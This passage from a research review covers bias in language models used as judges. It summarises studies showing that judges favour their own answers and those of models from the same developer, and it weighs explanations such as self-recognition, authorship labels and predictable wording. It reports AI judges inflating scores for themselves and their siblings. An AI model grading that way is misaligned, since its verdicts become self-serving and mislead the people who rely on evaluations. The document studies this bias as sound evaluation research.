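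When Awuni and colleagues repeated the test with the smaller model in each family as judge, the overall lift was 0.066, compared with 0.067 in the main test. This replication is harder to interpret because it used the same candidate answers, and they don't specify which of a family's two models wrote them. If the large judges in the main test were not grading their own answers, the small models probably wrote them and were therefore grading their own answers in the replication. The main test may then have measured family favoritism, and the replication self-preference.

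The lift was positive in all 72 versions of the analysis, which used different prompts, judge sizes and treatments of ties, but its size varied from 0.039 to 0.231. Removing Qwen as a judge lowered the average lift to 0.037, so the Qwen family contributes a large share of it.

### Predictable wording

Awuni and colleagues also measured *familiarity*, or how predictable an answer is to the judge, using the probability the judge assigned to each token. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other answers. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

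They then added the difference in predictability between the two answers in each pair to the regression. The coefficient for a shared family fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a 61% reduction. The remaining effect is statistically significant and multiplies the odds of a win by about 1.12.

The 61% figure does not establish how much of the favoritism familiarity causes, because shared training could make a sibling's text both easier to predict and closer to what the judge rates highly. The regression would then attribute an effect of shared training to familiarity. Adding a variable to this type of regression can also change an existing coefficient, even if the new variable explains nothing about the old one. The measurement covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

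### How much the choice of panel matters

Awuni and colleagues used the combined verdict of all four judges as a reference because that panel has one judge from each family. A panel in which one judge shared a family with a candidate reached a different outcome from the reference on 18.5% of pairs. The researchers also found that the 6.7-point lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of chat models. However, its win rates are a different quantity, and the study did not rerun the ranking.

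Not all of the 18.5% is favoritism, because any change in a panel alters some verdicts. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. A panel with only Gemma's judge disagreed with the reference on 58.3% of pairs, mostly because of position bias. A judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time, regardless of content, will change its verdict on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of pairs when the answers are swapped, and Gemma did so on 78.8%.

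Position bias also lowers measured favoritism, because verdicts that change when the order is swapped count as ties. On the pairs where judges gave the same verdict in both orders, the average lift was 0.211, three times the main figure. This isn't a better estimate of the true effect, because Qwen's judge contradicted itself least often and so contributed far more of these pairs than Gemma's did, and because judges may be most consistent on the pairs where their preferences are strongest.

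### Scores checked against human ratings

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) studied favoritism in models that score answers one at a time. They used human ratings to separate favoritism from answer quality and from a model's tendency to give high scores to all answers. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 questions and summarization requests. Three trained annotators rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the nine models then scored the same answers on the same qualities.

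Their regression predicts a judge's score as

judge's score = judge's baseline + β × human score + own-answer bonus + sibling bonus,

with a further adjustment for each of the six qualities. The baseline captures how generous the judge is, and β captures how closely it follows the human raters. Suppose an answer has a human score of 0.5 and the judge has a baseline of zero and a β of 0.8. The expected score is 0.40. If the judge gives 0.45 to siblings' answers of that quality, the sibling bonus is 0.05.

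Claude and GPT judges scored other models from their own developer higher than the human ratings warranted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, favored both Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral judges did not show this bias. In older data rated by crowdworkers, GPT-4 also favored its family. The effects were small in absolute terms, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so the gaps between models were small too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only about 0.02 apart, which is similar in size to the measured self-preference.

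The regression has no term for the answering model's strength and relies on the human scores to capture it. If those scores are noisy, the regression can have the same flaw as the row comparison, and any quality that the raters missed would appear as a sibling bonus for families that write well. The raters all gave the same score 81% of the time, but largely because most answers got high marks. Agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that such noise can inflate their estimates.

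Some of their checks are evidence against that explanation. The bias in Claude and GPT judges persisted when they removed the weakest models' answers and when they replaced the human ratings with scores from models in another family. Controlling for length made almost no difference. However, the results cover only models from 2024 and earlier, with just two models each from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families.

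### Checklists for code and medical advice

Pombal and colleagues measured family favoritism in checklist grading with the leniency ratio described earlier, in which 1 means that a judge treats failures by models from its own family like those of unrelated models. They tested twelve judges from five families. In the coding test, each checklist item was a unit test, a small program that checks whether the code gives the right output. In the medical test, HealthBench, the items were physicians' criteria, and five large models decided by majority vote which criteria an answer really met. The table gives the ratios for the best-known large model in each family.

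| Judge | Code: own failures | Code: siblings' failures | Medical: own failures | Medical: siblings' failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

An objective criterion evidently doesn't guarantee equal treatment. On code, every judge in the table was more lenient with its siblings than with unrelated models, though Gemma only barely. In a third test, which used mechanical instructions such as "no commas", the sibling ratios for all twelve judges were between 1.03 and 1.50, but most of the confidence intervals included 1.

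The huge ratios for GPT-5 come from a small denominator, since it wrongly passed only 1.9% of unrelated models' failed unit tests, compared with 38% of its own and about 22% of its sibling's. On medical advice, it wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of other families', a difference of less than 3 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick passed most code failures regardless of which model wrote the code, so its ratio was only 1.34 despite a gap of 20 percentage points.

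These ratios are also row comparisons, since they keep the judge fixed and change the model it evaluates. Strong models make subtle mistakes that are hard for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues found that 65% of GPT-5's failures were in solutions that the twelve judges as a group often misjudged, compared with 19% of the failures of the small Gemma 3 4B. A judge will therefore miss more of the failures of a strong model from its own developer, even if it has no preference for that model.

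This probably explains an odd result for gpt-oss-120B, the freely downloadable OpenAI model in the study. On code, it was more lenient with GPT-5, its only sibling, than with itself, with ratios of 8.95 and 5.97. Pombal and colleagues compared failures of similar difficulty for judges' own answers, and GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in the hardest three of four difficulty bands. They did not split the family ratios this way, so nobody knows how much of the 11.91 would remain.

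The medical scores allow a rough comparison of how related and unrelated judges rated the same model. Pombal and colleagues list how far each judge over- or underrated every model on a 100-point scale, after correcting for the judge's overall generosity. Gemma 3 27B overrated its smaller sibling Gemma 3 4B by 4.4 points, but Qwen 3 30B, an unrelated judge, overrated it by 4.9, so the Gemma result does not look like family favoritism. GPT-5 scored its sibling gpt-oss-120B 1.5 points too low, while the ten unrelated judges scored it 2.0 points too low on average. GPT-5 gave its own answers a clear bonus of 4.6 points, which did not extend to gpt-oss-120B.

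### Judges that favor outsiders

Two families in the medical test seem to have the opposite bias. Both Llama judges passed failing answers from other Llama models less often than failing answers from other families, with ratios of 0.72 and 0.78. Both Claude judges had ratios of about 0.9. Differences in the answers could again explain this. Llama's medical answers scored lowest, so their faults may have been easier to see.

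Pombal and colleagues tested this for judges' own answers by using only comparison models of similar quality. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90, an apparent bias against itself, to 1.13, a slight bias in its favor. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio stayed at 0.71. Claude's apparent harshness toward its own answers may therefore depend on the choice of comparison models, whereas Llama's seems to be real.

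The reference vote included a model from each of the five families, so a mistake that a judge shares with the voting model from its family may count as the right answer. When Pombal and colleagues removed the judge's own family from the vote, gpt-oss-120B's ratio for its own answers rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The other judges' ratios barely changed.

Extra reasoning did not remove the bias on mechanical instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% when it reasoned more, but its family ratio also rose, from 1.10 to between 1.40 and 1.53. The ratio can rise because the judge catches more faults in answers from unrelated models than in those from its own family, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the judge passed more of its family's failures than before.

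The study also examined length, predictability and self-recognition, but only for judges' own answers. On code, the self-preference ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of answers and 5.32 for the longest. Among the quarter of answers most predictable to the judge, where its own text and others' should be about equally familiar, the ratio was still 1.48. The ratio was 1.88 when judges correctly identified their own code and 0.72 when they didn't. On medical advice, the differences by length and recognition were in the same direction but much smaller. These results don't establish whether the same features affect how judges treat sibling models, whose text a judge may find familiar without mistaking it for its own.

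### One answer, several judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* avoids the row problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same medical answer. It is also the most current of these studies, with two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model ranked the eight models' answers to each of 620 questions from practicing physicians. Judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first than the other seven judges did, and their family's two answers 1.27 positions closer than judges from other families did.

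The second figure mixes family favoritism with self-preference, since half of the rankings behind it concern judges' own answers. Its size is still weak evidence that judges also favor their siblings. If they favored only their own answers, averaging in their neutral rankings of siblings would have cut the effect to about 0.6 positions.

The family average and the own-answer figure together give a rough estimate of the sibling effect. Let s be the lift judges give their own answers and t the lift they give their sibling's, both relative to judges from other families. The family average is (s + t)/2 = 1.27. The own-answer figure compares a judge with seven others, one of which is a sibling that also lifts the answer by t, so s − t/7 = 1.22. Solving the two equations gives about 1.39 positions for a judge's own answers and 1.16 for its sibling's.

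That would make family favoritism nearly as strong as self-preference, but the calculation holds only if the published averages weight every judge and answer equally. The study has no separate figure for how judges rank other models from their own developer. It also has no completed physician review to show whether judges from the same developer or judges from other developers ranked the answers better.

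Judges that read images show a similar pattern. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve models caption 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions, producing almost 1.3 million scores. To separate preference from quality, they put each judge's average scores on a common scale and measured how far each judge's score for a captioning model was from the twelve judges' average for that model. All twelve judges favored their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favored captions from other models in the LLaVA line, a series of open research models.

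Koyama and colleagues suggest that reused parts and overlapping training data may explain this preference. Some preferences also crossed family lines. For example, DeepSeek's model favored captions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study measures preference relative to the spread among the judges' scores, so its results don't show how many points a model gains from a judge in its own family. With twelve judges, the measure can't exceed about 3.3, and the strongest self-preference was close to that maximum, at 3.02. Where the judges nearly agree, a judge could get such a score by being only slightly more generous than the rest.

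### Why the results differ

The Llama results suggest that a judge's model family predicts little about how much it favors models from the same family. Llama judges gave other Llama models the smallest advantage in pairwise choices and no advantage in scores. They were more lenient toward them on code and less lenient on medical advice. These tests covered three generations of Llama models, from Llama 3 to Llama 4, and used different tasks and controls. A finding about "Llama judges" or "Claude judges" may not hold for the next release.

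The judging format probably explains some of the disagreement. In a pairwise choice, a slight preference for a sibling model can decide the verdict, whereas scoring lets the judge rate both answers highly. When nearly all scores are close to the maximum, the judge also has little room to raise a sibling's score. Pombal and colleagues compared formats on mechanical instructions and found much stronger self-preference in pairwise choices than in scores or checklists. They did not show that the same holds for siblings, but their result is consistent with Awuni and colleagues finding lifts in all four families, while scores and checklists gave mixed results.

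The choice of controls can bias the results in either direction. Noisy human ratings tend to exaggerate favoritism in families that write well, as does comparing subtle mistakes by a strong model from the judge's family with obvious mistakes by a weak model from another family. Reference panels that include a model from the judge's family tend to conceal favoritism, as do rules that turn contradictory verdicts into ties. GPT judges show a positive family effect in both the human-rating study and the checklist study, but both studies are vulnerable to exaggeration. The column comparisons are less vulnerable to this, but the one that most clearly excludes judges' own answers covers only open models that are now several generations old.

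Even a perfect column comparison can't separate favoritism toward a model family from a preference for traits that the family's answers share. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to describe such preferences. For each pair of answers, its toolkit uses a language model to label which one shows more of a trait, such as formality or confidence, and then checks how closely those labels match an evaluator's preferences. The resulting measure, *strength*, is the agreement beyond chance multiplied by the share of pairs in which one answer clearly shows more of the trait. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the trait is unrelated to the preferences.

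In preference data, the preference for formal language had a strength of 0.17 for OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.10 and 0.13 for the four groups of human annotations. The preference for structured formatting had a strength of 0.29 for the model and 0.22 to 0.26 for the people. If models from the judge's developer write more formally and use more headings than other models, these preferences alone can lead the judge to score them higher.

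A judge from the target model's family can inflate the target's score either because it favors that family or because it prefers the kind of writing the target produces. The inflation is the same in both cases, but the cause matters when choosing a replacement judge. Using a judge from another developer removes the favoritism toward the family, but Findeis and colleagues' measurements suggest checking the new judge's writing preferences too, because it may prefer the same kind of writing.

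## Self-recognition and authorship labels as causes

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng propose in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges favor their own writing because they recognize it. This would require *self-recognition*, a model's ability to tell text it wrote from text written by others. If the hypothesis is right, hiding who wrote an answer should weaken the bias. Telling a judge that it wrote an answer should strengthen the bias, even when the answer stays the same. Neither effect would follow if judges simply liked a style of writing that they also happen to produce.

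### Training models to recognize their own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues used 2,000 news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail collections. Each article came with a human summary, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 each wrote another. They then showed a model the article, the model's own summary and a summary from another source. In separate prompts, they asked which summary the model had written and which it preferred. Each score is the probability the model gave its own summary, averaged over both orders of the summaries, so 0.5 means the model leaned toward neither summary.

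GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy. Its average recognition score was 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail, while the scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were between 0.48 and 0.54. GPT-4 also had the strongest preference for its own summaries, although Roytburg and colleagues later found that it chose other models' inferior summaries even more often.

To test whether recognition drives preference, the researchers changed how well the models recognized themselves. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries with the correct answer to the authorship question. The training data had no labels for which summary was better. After GPT-3.5 trained on 500 XSUM articles, its recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.90. The training also carried over to the other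 collection. The results for Llama 2 are less clear. The paper reports accuracy above 90% after training, but its detailed results show recognition scores between 0.45 and 0.79, which are hard to reconcile with that figure.

The researchers also trained the models on questions unrelated to authorship, such as which summary was longer or had more vowels. The table shows how GPT-3.5 treated CNN/DailyMail summaries after different kinds of training on that dataset.

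| Training | Recognition of own summary | Preference for own summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Which summary did you write? | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Which is more readable? | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Which has more vowels? | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Which is longer? | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Recognition and preference rise and fall together in every row of the table. Panickssery and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis, because the link holds even when the training has nothing to do with authorship. But the table also fits a simpler explanation. All the prompts have nearly the same layout and ask for a "1" or a "2", so a model trained on one question about pairs of summaries may give the same answer to any other question about them. A model trained to count vowels would then pick the summary with more vowels both when asked which one it wrote and when asked which one it prefers, and the two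 scores would match without either causing the other.

The researchers tested one alternative explanation, that training had improved the models' writing and so raised their scores. In most cases, judges did not prefer the retrained models' new summaries to the old ones. The researchers also acknowledge that a correlation can't prove their hypothesis, and that proof would require tools for examining what happens inside the model.

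### How the question changes the answer

Later studies disagreed about whether models can recognize their own text. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trace much of the disagreement to how researchers asked the question. They tested 21 models from seven developers on answers to 250 requests, which covered summaries, general conversation, sensitive topics and code. Some prompts showed two answers and asked which one the model had written, while others showed a single answer and asked whether the model had written it. The researchers also varied where the answers appeared, either quoting them in the user's message or placing them in the conversation as if the model had just given them.

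Models recognized their own answers best when they could compare two. In that format, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (without extended reasoning) reached about 80% accuracy or more on all four kinds of request. With a single answer, most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to eighth. Typical accuracy was lower when the answers appeared in the model's own earlier turns than when the user's message quoted them.

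Some models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing in the two-answer format. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, tended to claim the other model's answer on several kinds of request. St. Amand and colleagues attribute this to a *quality heuristic*, a tendency to claim whichever answer seems better. A weak model that follows this rule will usually claim the other model's answer. A strong model will appear to have excellent self-recognition because its own answer is usually the better one.

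They checked this with ratings from Arena, a public site where people vote on which of two models answered better. If d is the judge's Arena rating minus the other model's, the fitted line for two answers quoted in the user's message is

recognition accuracy ≈ 0.60 + 0.15 × (d / 100).

A judge rated 100 points above the other model should identify its own answer about 75% of the time. If the other model is rated 100 points above the judge, the judge should succeed only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers asked the same models which answer was better, their choices correlated closely with their choices on the authorship question. Differences in preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the kind of request.

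A judge may identify an answer as its own because it rates the answer highly, rather than rating it highly because it recognizes it. This would reverse part of the original hypothesis, and any study that finds a correlation between recognition and preference has to account for it.

The quality heuristic doesn't fully explain the models' accuracy, however. At d = 0, where the two models have equal ratings, average accuracy was still 60%, and 17 of the 23 model setups in this analysis were clearly above 50%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.0 80B reached 78% and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 72%, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached only 53%. Quality could still explain some of the accuracy above 50%, because two models with the same overall rating may differ on a particular task, and the researchers did not control for length or correctness.

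### Recognition training and AlpacaEval rankings

St. Amand and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning test with newer models and a more realistic outcome. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B to recognize their own answers. They then had each model rank its own answers alongside those of other models on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0.

After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Training on single answers had smaller effects, of 0.14 and 0.37 places. Llama 3.1 8B instead ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training. The study doesn't establish whether training made the rankings more or less accurate.

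Another experiment trained models to identify a different model's answers as their own. After this training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked the answers it had learned to identify as its own, which were Qwen's, 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained the same way on answers from the larger GPT-OSS 120B, ranked those answers 0.33 places higher. Greater sensitivity to style alone would not explain why each judge's preference shifted toward the model whose answers it had learned to identify as its own.

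This is better evidence than the 2024 experiment, because ranking a list of answers differs more from the training task than a second question about the same pair does. It doesn't fully rule out habit, though, since a model that has practiced picking Qwen's answers may keep picking them whatever the question is, and the effect was largest when the training most resembled judging. The experiment shows that developers could create favoritism by training recognition, but not how much of the favoritism in ordinary judges arises this way.

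### Disguising the author

The 2024 paper suggested a test that needs no training, which is to alter a model's text until the model no longer recognizes it and see whether the preference disappears. Feng, a co-author of that paper, tried this with Mahbub in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025), using QuALITY, the multiple-choice test about long reading passages. Five models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families each chose an answer and gave a short reason. The researchers then had each model judge its own answer against another model's, and focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

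In these cases, judges that claimed to have written the wrong answer were more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63. An outside model replaced two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. This change made the judges less likely to recognize their answers and more likely to choose the rival's correct one.

Mahbub and Feng checked whether the edits worked by making the judge's answer worse. Judges with no answer of their own in the pair reacted much less to the same edits, and 30 human annotators found no difference in quality between the original and edited versions. The drop in preference therefore seems specific to judges reading their own text.

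It is less certain whether that something is recognition. The table shows results before and after the edits for four more judges the researchers tested. The recognition figures cover all cases, while the last two columns cover only those where the judge's own answer was wrong.

| Judge | Recognized own answer, before | After | Chose rival's correct answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
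| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Mistral Small almost never identified its own answers, yet it chose its own wrong answer about 73% of the time. It also improved the most after the edits, although its recognition barely changed. If explicit recognition caused the preference, Mistral should have had little preference before the edits.

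A second test, on programming problems, has a similar anomaly. An outside model rewrote the judge's code in a different style without changing what it did. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its faulty code with correct code by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rewriting raised the share of correct verdicts from 23% to 55%, while the model's recognition accuracy stayed at about 14%. Based on the percentages, the comparison probably covered only a few dozen problems, so it is weak evidence. But it is another reason to doubt that the edits work by preventing recognition. They may instead disrupt a preference for familiar text that the judge has even when it can't identify the author.

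Synonym edits can also make a judge less likely to choose its own answers when they are correct. With those cases included, six of nine judges became more accurate overall, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8% and Llama 4 Maverick's by 1.1%.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words. Recognition and self-preference both rose, though Mahbub and Feng had expected them to fall further.

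Their explanation is *shared belief*. Once the two answers have the same style, they differ mainly in what they claim, and the judge picks the one it agrees with. It also labels that answer as its own. This resembles the overconfidence that Chen, Wei and colleagues described, and it doesn't require the judge to recognize its own text.

To compare the two influences, the researchers swapped the reasons, pairing the judge's wrong choice with the rival's reason and the rival's correct choice with a reason the judge had written. The three larger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice, so in some cases the familiar wording outweighed their original answer. The two smaller judges became less likely to pick it. Style seems to influence larger models more, but larger models also tend to write more convincing reasons, which could explain the result.

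### Judging work that has no style

Editing an answer always leaves some of its style in place, so in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Songeun Chae and colleagues had models judge choices instead of writing. They gave ten recent models the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model picked the 20 it found most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times.

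The sentences came from the shared list, so no model could leave traces of its own wording. A simple statistical classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each one.

This experiment produced the raw gaps described earlier. To separate preference from quality, Chae and colleagues fitted

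score = overall average + β × own + judge + selecting model + selection,

where "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The last three terms adjust for the judge's generosity, the general strength of the model that made the selection, and the merits of that particular selection. What remains in β is self-preference.

With all ten judges, β was 0.181 points. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything similar scores, it was 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). These two judges had almost no raw preference for themselves, but uniform scoring can still create an apparent bias. If the other judges give Llama's selections low scores and Llama gives everything about 5.5, Llama will rate its own selections higher than the other judges do, which looks like self-preference.

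Excluding judges after seeing their scores could shape the result, so the researchers also kept all ten and let β vary between them. The average remained 0.181, but its confidence interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, so it was no longer statistically significant. The standard deviation between judges was 0.41, so a judge one standard deviation above the average would give its own selections about 0.59 extra points, and a judge one standard deviation below would take off about 0.23. The judges had no clear shared bias, but individual judges may still have favored or penalized their own work.

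Chae and colleagues speculate that the preference disappeared because the signature in the selections was too faint for the judges to recognize, which would fit the original hypothesis. A classifier could find the signature, but that is weak evidence about whether the judges could. The experiment also removed the judges' familiar wording, so it can't show whether recognition or familiar wording caused self-preference in other studies.

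### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

In the second experiment, the prompt stated who had made each selection. For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally when it didn't know the source. The judge then scored each selection twice more, once labeled "your own selection" and once attributed to "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

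| True source | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label.

Compared with the earlier unlabeled scores, the "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.15 points across the ten judges, and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28. About two thirds of the gap was therefore a penalty for work labeled as another model's. Six of the judges showed both effects. Among the other four, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 under the "own" label and hardly changed them under the "other" label, while GPT-5.5 didn't change its scores under the "own" label and lowered them by 0.34 under the "other"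 label.

The effect also appeared with ordinary text but was weaker. Ten models wrote 90 research proposals, which a separate model rewrote in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% of the range, compared with 7% for the story selections. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility, so a judge doesn't simply raise every score when text carries its own label.

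The 2024 paper had already found a similar effect in some models. When Panickssery and colleagues labeled the XSUM summaries with their true sources, GPT-4's preference for its own was 0.73. Swapping the labels lowered it to 0.32, so GPT-4 now favored the other source's summary when it was labeled as GPT-4's. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap only lowered the preference from 0.94 to 0.89, and labels had little effect on Llama 2. Those prompts named the models, so reputation could have affected the results, whereas the newer experiment ruled out that influence by using anonymous labels.

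These experiments show that information about authorship can change a judge's verdict. Because the prompt supplied that information, the experiments don't show whether judges normally identify the author themselves and act on it.

The structure of a conversation can also imply authorship. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rate an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own earlier action than when a user submits it for review. Simply stating that the model was the author had very little effect. Khullar and colleagues compared self-attribution with a neutral prompt. In the label experiment, that comparison gives only the smaller part of the effect, 0.15 points, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The tasks also differed, since judging whether code is safe leaves less room for taste than judging whether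 a story idea is original.

### Whether recognition could extend to siblings

None of these studies had a judge try to identify text by another model from its own developer. St. Amand and colleagues list "same family" as a possible meaning of "self" that they did not explore. The rubric study by Pombal and colleagues split its results by recognition only for judges' own answers. A judge might favor a sibling model's text because it mistakes the text for its own, or because it recognizes the text as a sibling's.

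Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 had no more trouble distinguishing its summaries from GPT-3.5's than from Llama 2's. This is a little indirect evidence against the idea that models mistake their siblings' texts for their own. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are only one pair of old models, and they differed considerably in ability. St. Amand and colleagues warn that when they compared only models with similar ratings, more of the pairs came from the same developer, and that shared training could raise or lower recognition in such pairs.

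Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues showed ten models single texts and asked which model had written each one. The models mostly named well-known families, whatever the true source, and most had accuracy close to chance. A judge with this bias would attribute many texts from other companies' models to its own developer, so any resulting favoritism would extend well beyond models in its own family.

The format of a neutrality audit makes recognition even harder because the judge never sees its sibling's writing next to an outsider's, whether it compares the two healthcare essays or scores one transcript at a time. Models performed close to chance on single answers even when asked whether they had written the text themselves.

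If judges rely on the quality heuristic, their mistakes about authorship should depend on which model is stronger. A large judge would tend to deny writing answers that came from a smaller or older model by the same developer, while an older judge might claim answers from its developer's newest model. Researchers could test for a family resemblance directly by showing a judge single answers, some from its developer's other models and some from unrelated models of similar quality, and asking whether it wrote each one. If it claimed 40% of the first group and 30% of the second, the difference would suggest a family resemblance. The data published by St. Amand and colleagues may already allow this comparison, since their models include four from Anthropic and five from OpenAI.

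Even a judge that correctly identified a sibling might not favor it, because a sibling is also "another language model", the label that lowered scores in the experiment by Chae and colleagues. They did not test a label such as "a model from your developer", so it is unclear whether that would raise or lower scores. The evidence on brand names is also mixed. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which the name Claude raised scores from judges of several developers, while the name Gemini lowered them even when Gemini was the judge. If a target mentioned its name or developer during an audit conversation, the judge would have that information without recognizing the target's text, and the score could rise or fall as a result.

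## Familiar wording and shared errors as causes

A judge could favor a sibling model's answers without recognizing who wrote them. It may find the sibling's wording easy to predict, it may share the sibling's errors, or one model may have been trained on the other's answers. These explanations don't require self-recognition, so they apply to a sibling's answers as directly as to the judge's own.

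### Predictable wording

Researchers usually measure familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token).

Suppose a judge assigns the four tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, so the answer's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the judge is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. The log-probabilities that Awuni and colleagues measured correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and 4 for other answers.

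Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges prefer their own answers because those answers are predictable to them. They tested eight early chatbots as judges on 33,000 conversations from the voting site Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest self-preference among the eight judges.

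GPT-4 usually did write the better answer, so that figure is less damaging than it sounds. In the 2,238 comparisons behind it, users chose GPT-4's answer 1,960 times (88%) and GPT-4 chose it 2,012 times (90%). GPT-4 therefore overstated its own win rate by only about 2 points, although it often chose its own answer in the few cases where users preferred the other one.

To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity and compared how often the judge and the users picked a given answer within each group. The users' votes matter because predictable text may simply be clearer. Four of the six judges favored the predictable answer more strongly than users did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, these four judges chose their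 own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers, so their preference seemed to depend on how predictable the text was rather than on who wrote it.

Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favored predictable answers more than users did, although they had written none of the answers in the collection. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so the test excludes the judge with the strongest self-preference. The studies of family favoritism and checklist grading described earlier only partly fit the hypothesis. Awuni and colleagues found that predictability statistically accounted for 61% of the family effect, but Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference on code among the answers most predictable to the judge.

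In other work, too, familiar wording leaves much of the judges' preferences unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared the preferences of the judge model M-Prometheus-14B with the difference in perplexity between two answers. The correlations were between −0.3 and −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge chose an English answer more readily when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English. Familiar wording can't explain the label experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* either, since the judges scored identical material differently.

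Familiarity may also lead models to favor text from other families, since models from different developers learn from much of the same text and the same wording may be familiar to them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. Each model picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

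Żatuchin then controlled for each writer's general appeal and each judge's general leaning, much as Awuni and colleagues did. The remaining advantage for a judge's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same developer, showed no extra preference for each other's text. However, one pair is too few to generalize from, and the test would probably miss an advantage below about 3 points. The judges were also choosing between a person's text and a model's, so differences in style between models may hardly matter.

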